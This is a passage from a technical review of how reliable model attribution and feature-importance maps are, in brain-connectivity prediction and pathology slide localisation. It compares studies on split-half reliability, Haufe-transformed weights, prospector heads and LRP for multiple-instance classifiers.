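| Crystallised intelligence: LASSO | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Crystallised intelligence: ridge | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Crystallised intelligence: kernel ridge | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Sex: LASSO | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Sex: ridge | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Sex: kernel ridge | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Of the three cognitive measures, crystallised intelligence gave the most favourable result. For fluid intelligence, a measure of reasoning, the ICC of the ridge weights was 0.11. In one typical split, the transformed map gave positive weight to the temporal cortex in the first half of the sample, and more to the prefrontal cortex and striatum in the second half. Two laboratories that each had one of these halves could have published quite different accounts of which brain regions are involved in reasoning.

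The same scans gave more reliable weights for sex than for cognition, so noisy scans can't be the whole explanation. Tian and Zalesky suggest that people use different mental strategies to solve the same problems, and that a model may fit whichever strategy is common in its sample. A simpler possibility is that cognition is more weakly related to these connections, which would also explain the lower accuracy.

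They then doubled the sample to 400 people per half. Reliability generally improved, but only a little, and it remained below 0.4 for cognition.

Many earlier papers reported good agreement between importance scores because they compared models from different cross-validation folds. In ten-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the participants into ten parts and trains ten models, each leaving out one part. With 200 people, each model trains on 180, and any two models share 160 of them. Tian and Zalesky found an ICC above 0.98 between such models, but poor agreement between models trained on separate people. The high ICC was therefore due to the overlap between training samples.

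They also found an apparent trade-off between reliability and accuracy. When they reduced the number of atlas regions from 300 to 15, the ICC for cognition rose from below 0.1 to above 0.3, but accuracy fell by between 9% and 45%. Averaging over larger regions reduces noise, but the 15-region map has only 105 connections and can't be used to identify a small circuit. Reliability doesn't depend only on the number of features, since the 376-region atlas gave more reliable weights than the 300-region one, which was made with a different method.

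### Thousands of children

Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They used scans of 5,260 unrelated children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study to predict 36 measures: 16 of cognition, 11 of mental health and 9 of personality traits related to impulsivity. They grouped the study's scanning sites into ten clusters and split these into two halves of five in all 126 possible ways.

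The full sample has about 2,630 children in each half. The table gives the averages for cognition at that size.

| Model | Accuracy | ICC of original scores | ICC after Haufe transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| LASSO | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The original scores are the weights for the first three models and a form of permutation importance for the random forest. For kernel ridge, the ICC of the transformed weights was lower for personality (0.57) and mental health (0.53), which the models also predicted less accurately.

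Chen and colleagues also drew samples of 200, 400, 1,000 and 1,500 children. Transformed weights from a sample of 200 were more reliable than original weights from 2,630 children per half. The difference in sample size may be even larger, because they took a tenth of each sample from each of the ten clusters, which would put only 100 of the 200 children in each half. Elsewhere, though, they treat the sample sizes as the size of one half.

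Even with an ICC of 0.75, which is excellent by convention, about half of the connections in the top tenth would change from one group of 2,630 children to the next, by the calculation above. Researchers therefore can't rely on such a map to choose one connection for further study, though they can probably use it to describe a broad pattern.

More people don't guarantee more reliable weights. Tian and Zalesky's ridge weights for crystallised intelligence had an ICC of 0.15 with 200 adults per half, higher than the 0.08 here. The adults had an hour of scanning and the children at most 20 minutes, and the measures differed too. The strength of the penalty may also matter. Ridge regression gives the weights

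$$\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

Ridge regression with no penalty ($\lambda = 0$) gives the minimum-norm fit. As the penalty becomes very large, the weights approach $X^\top y/\lambda$, which ranks the connections by their individual covariances with the trait. Individual associations are fairly reliable, with an ICC of 0.58 for cognition in the full sample. A researcher could therefore make ridge weights more reliable by setting the penalty too high, but the predictions would be somewhat less accurate.

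### How different weights give the same transformed map

Four connections are enough to show why replacing weights by covariances with the prediction, as the Haufe transformation does, makes such a difference to reliability. Let each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.9 between the first two and none between the others. Suppose the model from one half puts all its weight on the first connection and the model from the other half puts it all on the second:

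| | First half | Second half | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.33 |
| Transformed weights | 1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.99 |

The two models make similar predictions because the first two connections are nearly interchangeable. The training data barely determine how to divide the weight between them. The transformation marks both connections, regardless of which one the model uses.

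Chen and colleagues derive a formula that makes this precise for data from a linear model. If $\Delta w$ is the error in the weights and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the features, the average squared error of the predictions is

$$\sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta w^\top \Sigma\, \Delta w\bigr]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is noise that no model could predict. If the first half's weights are the true ones, the second half's are off by (1, −1, 0, 0), up to sign. The squared length of that error is 2, but it adds only 0.2 to the prediction error, and the squared error in the transformed weights is just 0.02. Errors that hardly affect the predictions are also the ones that the transformation removes.

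The formula also gives a reason to expect accuracy and reliability to rise together. They did so across the 36 measures, with a correlation of 0.78 for transformed kernel ridge weights and 0.97 for the original weights. Tian and Zalesky's trade-off is therefore not universal, though it may still hold across atlases, since Chen and colleagues used only one.

Choosing the most accurate model is a poor way to get reliable scores. Ridge regression predicted cognition best, but its transformed weights were less reliable than those of kernel ridge regression, which predicted it worst.

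### Reliable scores that are wrong

Two halves of a dataset can agree on a wrong answer. Let $f_G$ be the true importance scores, $f_S$ the scores estimated from a sample, and $\bar f_S$ their average over all possible samples. Chen and colleagues split the expected error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_G - f_S\rVert^2 = \lVert f_G - \bar f_S\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_S - \bar f_S\rVert^2$$

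The first part is bias, the error that remains after averaging over many samples. The second is variance, how much results differ from sample to sample. Split-half reliability reflects only the variance.

Suppose a connection's true importance is 1. One method scores it 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 in four samples, so its squared bias is 0.25 and its variance is 0.005. Another scores it 0, 2, 0.5 and 1.5, with no bias and a variance of 0.625. The first method is more reliable and has the smaller total error, but extra samples would not move its average from 0.5 towards 1. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a penalty so strong that it drives every weight to zero, which produces the same useless map each time.

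Some of the reliability of transformed weights may come from the scans alone. Suppose one pattern $u$ dominates the differences between people, perhaps because drowsiness shifts many connections at once. The covariance matrix is then close to $\lambda u u^\top$, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the pattern, and the transformed weights are

$$\Sigma w \approx \lambda\,(u^\top w)\,u$$

The map is roughly $u$ multiplied by a number, whatever the weights are. The maps from two halves therefore agree almost perfectly if their numbers have the same sign, and are nearly opposite if the signs differ. Real scans are less extreme, but Tian and Zalesky's results fit this pattern. For ridge predictions of fluid intelligence, the transformation raised the average ICC only from 0.11 to 0.18, while its standard deviation across splits rose from 0.04 to 0.25.

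A confounder could produce a reliable map in the same way. Marek and colleagues (2026) report that socioeconomic status has the strongest associations with brain organisation of everything measured in the ABCD study. These associations are mainly in motor and sensory areas, and the researchers link them to poor sleep and stress. If children from poorer neighbourhoods sleep worse and also score lower on tests, a model could predict the scores partly from signs of tiredness. The maps from both halves of the sample would then highlight the same connections, but those connections would be a poor guide to the circuits for reasoning. Repeating the analysis among children of similar socioeconomic status would help test this.

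### Little evidence on deep networks

Nearly all these results come from linear models. Tian and Zalesky left out deep networks because it is harder to tell how they relate each connection to the trait. Chen and colleagues' only nonlinear model was the random forest. Its 100 trees could use at most 1,500 of the 87,571 connections, and a different 1,500 might predict equally well, so an ICC of 0.01 for its importance scores isn't surprising.

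There appear to be no comparable measurements at several sample sizes for gradient, LRP or SHAP maps of deep networks on brain scans. The linear results apply to attribution methods used on linear models, because the scores change whenever the learned weights do.

A deep network could do better or worse. If its first layer is fully connected, its maps could retain randomness from the starting weights, though pretraining or a different design could reduce the problem. Researchers could test this directly on the brain scans with planted lesions in the *EXACT* benchmark by training the same network on 100, 300 and 900 scans and comparing each set of maps with the known lesions and with one another.

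Researchers continue to interpret such scores. *Machine learning combined with resting-state functional MRI to characterize functional brain differences* (2026), a study of depression after stroke, selects features with the LASSO, trains a classifier on them and uses SHAP to find the important ones. It treats the neurobiological plausibility of these features as a strength, though it calls the findings exploratory. SHAP can rank only the features that the LASSO kept, and the LASSO had the least reliable weights of the three regressions in both large tests. Other researchers have adopted the correction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (2026) reports Haufe-transformed kernel ridge weights and explains why the original weights would be misleading.

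### Predicting from discarded connections

Many brain studies select features before training, often keeping the 10% of connections most strongly associated with the trait. In *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers*, Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested what the discarded connections could predict. They used four datasets with more than 12,000 participants and 13 outcomes covering cognition, development and psychiatric symptoms.

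For each outcome, they ranked the connections by strength of association, divided them into ten non-overlapping groups, and trained a separate model on each group. Groups two to nine predicted about as well as the top group, and sometimes better, according to *Noise is the Signal*, Yale's account in Neuroscience News. The models pointed to different brain networks. The result also held in tests on outside data and for structural connections, which are the brain's physical wiring as estimated by a different kind of scan.

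The abstract of the preprint, *Overlooked features lead to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers*, reports "similar prediction accuracies" for the overlooked connections. The published abstract makes the weaker claim that these connections can achieve significant accuracies, which may mean only that they predict better than chance.

Connections that each predict a trait weakly can predict it well together. If 100 independent connections each have a correlation of 0.03 with a trait, their best combination has a correlation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.03^2} = 0.3$, as high as the accuracies in these studies. Real connections also overlap a great deal. With 419 regions, each connection shares a region with 834 others, so removing the top tenth of connections leaves many closely related ones.

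This experiment undermines the common inference that the selected brain network is the only one related to the trait. Like ROAR, which retrains a model without the highest-ranked pixels, it can't show that the original map misrepresented its model.

Adkinson and colleagues suggest that the disregarded connections may be just as meaningful. In the press account, Adkinson says overlooked networks might be better treatment targets for some patients. Prediction accuracy alone can't establish either claim. A lower-ranked group could predict depression because it contains a second circuit involved in the illness, because it is correlated with the first circuit, or because drowsiness affects the whole brain. Training a model on two groups together would help separate these explanations. If adding group five to group one improves the predictions, group five contains information that group one lacks,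 though that information could still come from a confounder.

### More people, longer scans and borrowed models

A laboratory with 100 patients can't easily recruit 2,500 more, but it may be able to scan each patient for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, measured how much this improves prediction. In the Human Connectome Project, scanning 200 people for 14 minutes each gave an accuracy of 0.33 for overall cognition. Extending the scans to 58 minutes raised the accuracy to 0.40, while increasing the sample to 700 people instead raised it to 0.45.

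Ooi and colleagues explain this by two sources of uncertainty. The variance of the estimated weights falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of people, and the variance of each person's measured connections falls in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the scan time. A longer scan measures the same people more precisely, but it can't make up for having few of them. Because recruiting each participant also costs money, they recommend scans of at least 30 minutes, which save an average of 22% compared with 10-minute scans.

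These figures are for prediction accuracy, and importance scores may not improve at the same rate. Tian and Zalesky's participants were each scanned for an hour, yet even with 200 participants in each half, the weights for cognition had ICCs of at most 0.25. Longer scans are therefore unlikely to make a small study's weights reliable.

Generating artificial participants is cheaper than either option. *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices* (2025) trains a network to produce additional brain scans and reports that the weights vary less than with a rival generator. But it measured this variation across repeated cross-validation folds, which share most of their real participants. The paper warns that low variance doesn't prove the weights are right.

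Transfer from large datasets is more promising, at least for prediction. Chen, An and colleagues use a technique called meta-matching, which relies on correlations between traits. The original version trains a deep network on the UK Biobank, a British health study, to predict 67 traits. A second model, trained on a small study's data, then combines those 67 predictions to predict the trait of interest in that study. The newer versions learn from five datasets, the largest with 36,834 people.

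All versions predicted much better than kernel ridge regression trained on the small dataset alone. They also beat ordinary transfer learning, which continues training the large network on the new participants. With fewer than 50 participants, ordinary transfer learning did worse than kernel ridge regression.

Better predictions don't by themselves show that the importance scores are better, but the simplest form of meta-matching suggests what to expect. If the second model is a weighted sum of the 67 predictions $g_j(x)$, with weights $a_j$, its input gradient is

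$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{67} a_j\, \nabla g_j(x)$$

The 67 gradients come from the large dataset and stay fixed, so the small study has to estimate only 67 numbers instead of 87,571. Two laboratories with 50 patients each would probably get much more similar maps this way than if they had used only their own data.

But each map would be a mixture of maps for other traits. If a rare disorder depends on a connection that none of the 67 traits involves, no choice of $a_j$ can highlight it. The two laboratories would agree on a map that leaves it out, and split-half reliability would not reveal the omission. A better test would take a trait measured in thousands of people, apply the method to only 50 of them, and compare its map with one from a model trained on all the others.

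## Few labelled slides, proteins and documents

A pathology laboratory with few labelled slides can also use larger datasets, as meta-matching does for brain scans. Machiraju and colleagues do this with prospector heads, their alternative to training a classifier and explaining it afterwards. A prospector head works on the output of a pretrained encoder, a network that turns a patch of tissue, a sentence or an amino acid into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder stays fixed, so the labelled samples only have to determine a few hundred weights.

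### From patches to a map

For a pathology slide, the method has five steps:

1. Cut the slide into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, discard the empty glass, and run the encoder on each remaining patch.
2. Group the embeddings of the training patches into $K$ clusters, called concepts, without using any labels. Each slide becomes a mosaic of concept numbers.
3. Count how often each concept occurs in a slide, and how often each pair of concepts occurs within $r$ patches of each other.
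4. Weight each concept and pair by how much more common it is in tumour slides than in healthy ones.
5. Score each patch by adding up the weights of the concepts and pairs around it.

If a concept or pair has an average frequency of $\bar z_1$ in tumour slides and $\bar z_0$ in healthy ones, its weight is the fold change

$$\omega = \log_2 \bar z_1 - \log_2 \bar z_0$$

The method can set a weight to zero if the fold change is small or not statistically significant. A variant fits the weights by logistic regression instead, but the fold changes worked better in almost every setting. The score of patch $i$ is

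$$a_i = \sum_{j} \omega(c_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} \omega(c_j, c_k)$$

where $c_j$ is the concept of patch $j$, and the sums run over the patches and pairs of patches within $r$ steps of patch $i$.

Suppose patches of dark, crowded cells make up 4% of tumour slides and 1% of healthy ones, which gives them a weight of $\log_2 4 = 2$. Pairs of a dark patch and a patch full of immune cells are twice as common in tumour slides, so they get a weight of 1. All other weights are 0. A row of seven patches contains, in order, fat, fat, immune, dark, immune, fat, fat. With $r = 1$, their scores are 0, 0, 3, 4, 3, 0, 0. If only the dark patch is tumour, the map is centred correctly but also highlights the immune patches on either side.

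There are $K$ weights for single concepts, $K$ for pairs of the same concept, and one for each pair of different concepts, so the maximum number is

$$2K + \binom{K}{2}$$

For $K = 15$, which gave the best result on slides, this is 30 + 105 = 135. A linear classifier on the pixels of a single patch would need 150,528 weights.

The method can also use more weights than there are labelled slides. The maximum is 495 when $K = 30$, and one of the heads below used that setting with 218 slides. In the linear model with 10,000 features, having more weights than samples spread the credit over false features because the fit chose all the weights jointly. This method avoids that problem because each fold change depends only on its own concept or pair. A suppressor variable also gets no credit if it is equally common in both classes, but a pen mark that is more common on tumour slides would get a high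 weight.

### Tumours in lymph nodes

CAMELYON16 is a public collection of lymph node slides, some of which contain breast cancer that has spread. Machiraju and colleagues trained on 218 slides, 107 of them with tumour, and tested on 123. The table shows the AUPRC for locating the tumour. The middle column gives the result when each patch is scored by the encoder's probability that it is tumour.

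| Encoder | Patch probability | Prospector head |
|---|---|---|
| PLIP, pretrained on pathology images with text | 0.163 | 0.470 |
| CLIP, pretrained on general images with text | 0.149 | 0.330 |
| ViT, trained on patches of the slides with slide labels | 0.207 | 0.210 |
| tile2vec, trained on patches of the slides without labels | – | 0.212 |

The reported gain of 26.3 points is for PLIP with a prospector head over the ViT's patch probabilities. The gain is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison changes both the encoder and the attribution method. With the ViT as encoder in both cases, the prospector head adds only 0.3 points.

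The gains with PLIP and CLIP are large, but their baselines were not trained on labelled slides. The baselines compared each patch with the phrases "normal lymph node" and "lymph node metastasis". The prospector heads learned from 218 labels, which may explain part of their advantage.

The ViT learned from the labels, but crudely, because each patch inherited its slide's label. If tumour fills 5% of a slide, 95% of its patches are healthy but labelled "tumour". The only other baseline was the ViT's attention, which scored 0.158.

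None of the slide baselines used gradients or SHAP. A fairer test of post-hoc attribution would train a slide classifier on PLIP embeddings with the same 218 labels, then explain it with several methods. Gradients require little enough computation to be included. Machiraju and colleagues write that they excluded LIME because it needs a true label for each input it explains. That reason is weak, since LIME fits the classifier's own scores. Their reason for excluding FastSHAP, the computation needed to train it, is better.

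### Zinc binding sites in proteins

The protein test does include post-hoc explanations. The task was to find the amino acids that bind zinc, given only a label for the whole protein. The dataset has 1,263 enzymes: 610 bind zinc and 653 bind other metals. Machiraju and colleagues removed four that caused errors, then trained on 1,007 and tested on 252.

They trained a graph attention network, which passes information between neighbouring amino acids, and explained it with its attention weights, SHAP and GNNExplainer, a method designed for such networks. Each approach used three encoders. COLLAPSE describes the three-dimensional structure around an amino acid, ESM2 is a language model for protein sequences, and the simplest records only which amino acid is present.

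| Encoder | SHAP, AUPRC | Prospector, AUPRC | Best explanation, fixed cut-offs | Prospector, fixed cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAPSE | 0.370 | 0.640 | 0.266 | 0.323 |
| ESM2 | 0.304 | 0.082 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| Amino acid only | 0.420 | 0.405 | 0.121 | 0.354 |

The 22.0-point gain again comes from comparing different encoders. COLLAPSE with a prospector head scored 0.640, while SHAP with the simplest encoder scored 0.420. SHAP had the higher AUPRC with two of the three encoders.

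The last two columns show a second score, the average precision at eleven fixed cut-offs. SHAP's advantage disappears on this score. With the simplest encoder, it falls from 0.420 to 0.062.

One possible cause is the way some software calculates AUPRC. Suppose a map gives the same score to all 300 amino acids of a protein, four of which bind zinc. The precision-recall curve then has only two points. By convention, precision is 1 at a recall of 0, and at a recall of 1 it is 4/300. A straight line between them encloses an area of

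$$\frac{1 + 4/300}{2} \approx 0.51$$

although the map contains no information. Averaging the precision at each true amino acid would give 0.013. Machiraju and colleagues observed that results for many proteins clustered around 0.5 and concluded that the fixed cut-offs reflect performance on this task more clearly. Ties in the scores would explain that cluster.

The same effect may have helped PLIP on the slides. Its best head zeroed every fold change below a factor of four, which can leave many patches tied. With fixed cut-offs, PLIP's prospector head scored 0.300 and the ViT's probabilities 0.212, so the gain shrinks from 26.3 to 8.8 points. The smaller gain is little more than one standard error if the errors in the two scores are independent.

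The prospector head's result with the simplest encoder is impressive. Three or four cysteines often hold the zinc in place, and cysteines rarely cluster this way elsewhere, so counting neighbouring amino acids is enough to find many of these sites without a large pretrained model.

### Genetics sentences in medical articles

The third test uses encyclopaedia articles about diseases. An article is positive if it has a section on genetics, and the task is to find the sentences from that section. Of the 2,513 training articles, 336 were positive.

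| Method | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| MiniLM with a prospector head | 0.711 |
| MiniLM with a small network trained on sentence labels | 0.626 |
| DeBERTa, asked whether each sentence is about genetics | 0.584 |
| DeBERTa, SHAP | 0.292 |
| DeBERTa, attention | 0.217 |

MiniLM and DeBERTa are pretrained language models, and DeBERTa is the larger. The reported gain of 8.5 points is over the small network, which learned directly from sentences labelled by section and is not a post-hoc explanation. The prospector head did not get those labels, so beating the network looks remarkable.

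But the small network learned from only 5,000 sampled sentences, and it judged each one separately. The prospector head also used the neighbouring sentences, which helps a lot because the genetics sentences in an article come in a block. If a classifier labelled 80% of sentences correctly, with independent errors, a majority vote over five sentences from the same section would be right 94% of the time. Averaging the small network's scores over neighbouring sentences would show how much of the 8.5 points comes from using neighbours.

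SHAP did much worse than the prospector head here and took about 18 minutes per document, compared with a tenth of a second for the prospector head. Part of that gap in time is due to DeBERTa's size. SHAP also explained a model that had never been trained on the article labels, so its low score is weak evidence about how well it would explain a trained classifier.

### Outlines used for tuning

The prospector heads learned their weights from labels for whole slides, proteins and articles, but Machiraju and colleagues chose the settings with more detailed information. For each slide encoder, they tried more than 300 combinations of $K$, $r$, thresholds and weighting method, and kept the one that best located the known tumour regions in the training slides. They also tuned baselines with known regions and didn't use the test slides to choose settings, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

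It does mean the results describe a laboratory that already has tumour outlines for its training slides, and could use them to train a segmentation network instead. A laboratory with only slide labels would have to choose the settings another way, and might get worse maps. It couldn't simply use classification accuracy, because the fold-change version doesn't predict a class.

### The number of samples never changed

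Machiraju and colleagues describe their method as data-efficient, but none of their experiments varies the number of training samples, so they don't isolate the effect of having few. Their robustness analysis varies the size of the target region and how scattered it is. Most encoders located larger regions better, and very scattered regions were difficult to locate.

The argument from the small number of weights is plausible, but the significance test sets a lower limit on the number of slides. With the settings of the best PLIP head, a weight survives only if its p-value is below 0.01/135, or 0.000074. Suppose there are eight tumour slides and eight healthy ones, and a concept is more common in every tumour slide than in any healthy one. The exact two-sided test that the method uses for comparing the classes then gives

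$$p = \frac{2}{\binom{16}{8}} = \frac{2}{12{,}870} \approx 0.00016$$

which is too high. Every weight would be zero and the map would be blank. Nine slides of each class are the minimum for even a perfect marker, and a concept that appears in only some tumour slides needs many more. A user can relax the threshold, at the cost of more false concepts.

Slide classifiers also have trouble with few samples. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020) reports that about half the classifiers of one standard type failed to learn a solution that generalised when trained on small fractions of the available cases. An attribution map can't correct that failure. CLAM, the design the paper proposes, did better, so the number of slides needed depends on the classifier. These results are for classification and don't show how localisation changes with the number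 of slides.

Comparing the two approaches on scarce data would require training both on, say, 20, 50, 100 and 218 slides, with the same encoder and the same information for tuning. If the prospector head's lead grew as the number of slides fell, that would support the claim that it is data-efficient.

### A map that does not explain the classifier

Machiraju and colleagues state that their method, the prospector head, is "specifically not designed to be an *explanation* of a model's reasoning". It locates patterns associated with the class but can't show what a separate classifier used.

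The prospector heads paper suggests that a user could screen samples with a classifier and then swap in a prospector head to locate the evidence. The diagnosis and the map would then come from different models. If the classifier relied on a pen mark on the slide, the map could still highlight the tumour, and a doctor would not notice the flaw.

### Explaining slide classifiers better

*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) improves the explanation without changing the classifier. Slide classifiers commonly use multiple instance learning (MIL), which learns from one label for a whole collection of patches. The classifier combines the patch embeddings to predict the label, and the simplest attention-based version takes a weighted average of them. Researchers usually plot the attention weights as the explanation heatmap.

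Attention doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, as a slide with three patches shows:

| Patch | Attention | Evidence for tumour | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −3 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The attention map gives the first two patches the same colour, although they have opposite effects. Hense and colleagues adapted LRP to pass relevance back through the attention step while treating the attention weights as constants. In this example, LRP gives exactly the contributions in the last column.

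Treating the attention weights as constants ignores how removing a patch shifts its attention to the others. Without patch 1, the score becomes (0.4 × −3)/0.6 = −2. It falls by 2, although LRP attributed only 1.2 to the patch.

They tested the explanations on collections of handwritten digits with known answers. In one task, 4, 6 and 8 count in favour of the class and 5, 7 and 9 against it. In another, the class depends on whether the collection contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a digit's importance depends on the others. The table gives the AUPRC, averaged over evidence for and against, for a transformer-based classifier. "Single" means running the classifier on one digit at a time.

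| Method | For and against | Consecutive digits |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Single | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Attention | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Post-hoc explanations can therefore recover planted evidence well, at least in simple data. Attention was barely better than random scores in both tasks, which matters for the prospector results because attention was one of only two types of baseline on the slides.

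Hense and colleagues measured faithfulness on real slides by removing patches in order of importance and averaging the classifier's probability for the original class over the removals. A lower average is better. For the transformer on CAMELYON16, the average was 0.29 with LRP, 0.42 with Single, 0.63 with attention and 0.95 with a random order. These averages don't measure localisation, so they can't be compared with the prospector head's AUPRC of 0.470.

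### Newer encoders

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) extended this work to two recent pathology encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*. They combined each encoder with three types of MIL classifier and ten datasets, for a total of 60 settings. For each map, they removed patches from most to least important, then repeated the test in the opposite order. The larger the gap between the two resulting curves, the more faithful the map.

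They ranked six methods and a random baseline from 1 to 7 on each slide. Single had the best average rank, 1.8, followed by LRP with 2.1 and Integrated Gradients with 2.8. Attention and two simpler gradient methods had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9, and their maps were generally about as faithful as random ones. Two members of the team helped invent LRP, but Single came from another group.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removing patches doesn't create unfamiliar inputs, because MIL classifiers accept any number of patches. Removing patches is better than pasting in grey squares, but a slide reduced to the least important 1% of its patches is still unlike the slides in training.

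The rankings also changed between the two studies. In the 2024 study, Integrated Gradients did about as badly as a random order with the transformer on three of the four datasets, but in the 2026 study it was among the best methods. The two studies used different encoders, transformer details and scores. A laboratory should therefore run the removal test, which requires no outlines, on its own classifier.

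The new encoders also weaken the claim that post-hoc attribution needs a lot of labelled data, though the number of slides needed depends heavily on how visible the evidence is. On CAMELYON16, which has 399 slides in total, the classifiers reached AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00. For predicting a TP53 mutation from 471 lung cancer slides, the AUROCs were only 0.62 to 0.71.

A better encoder doesn't guarantee a better attention map. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026) compared measured gene activity across slices of brain tumours with attention maps from five foundation models and an older network. Smooth, coherent maps did not necessarily mark biologically meaningful regions. The encoders also ranked differently on patients from another source than on the original patients. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues made a similar comparison, intended for LRP or other faithful maps, and showed as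 a proof of concept that a gene-activity model's heatmaps can correlate with the measured activity.

Some errors come from the way software displays attention. A common formula rescales the weights within each slide:

$$a'_k = \frac{a_k - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

When attention scores are rescaled so that the maximum is 1, the highest-scoring patch gets a 1 even on a healthy slide. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) found strong false alarms in attention maps of tumour-free CAMELYON16 slides. Mapping each patch's tumour probability instead, calculated from the same kind of classifier, removed most of these false alarms and located the tumours better. This was a visual comparison of parts of five slides.

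*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) instead changes the reference input. It compares a slide's embeddings with embeddings sampled from non-tumour tissue, much as a prospector head compares tumour slides with healthy ones. It still explains the classifier, so it can reveal when the classifier relies on a pen mark.

A heatmap also can't show how a classifier combines evidence from different places. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a classifier's behaviour matches rules that people can read. One such rule could be that the classifier needs both tumour cells and immune cells to predict an infection.

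Localisation with very few labels has been tested less carefully. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) adapts pretrained pathology models to new tasks with a handful of examples, and shows an attention heatmap beside a pathologist's outline of a lung tumour. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) had pathologists review its heatmaps, but presents them as qualitative evidence, not pixel-level validation. A pathologist's approval of selected examples can't show how often the maps miss a tumour.
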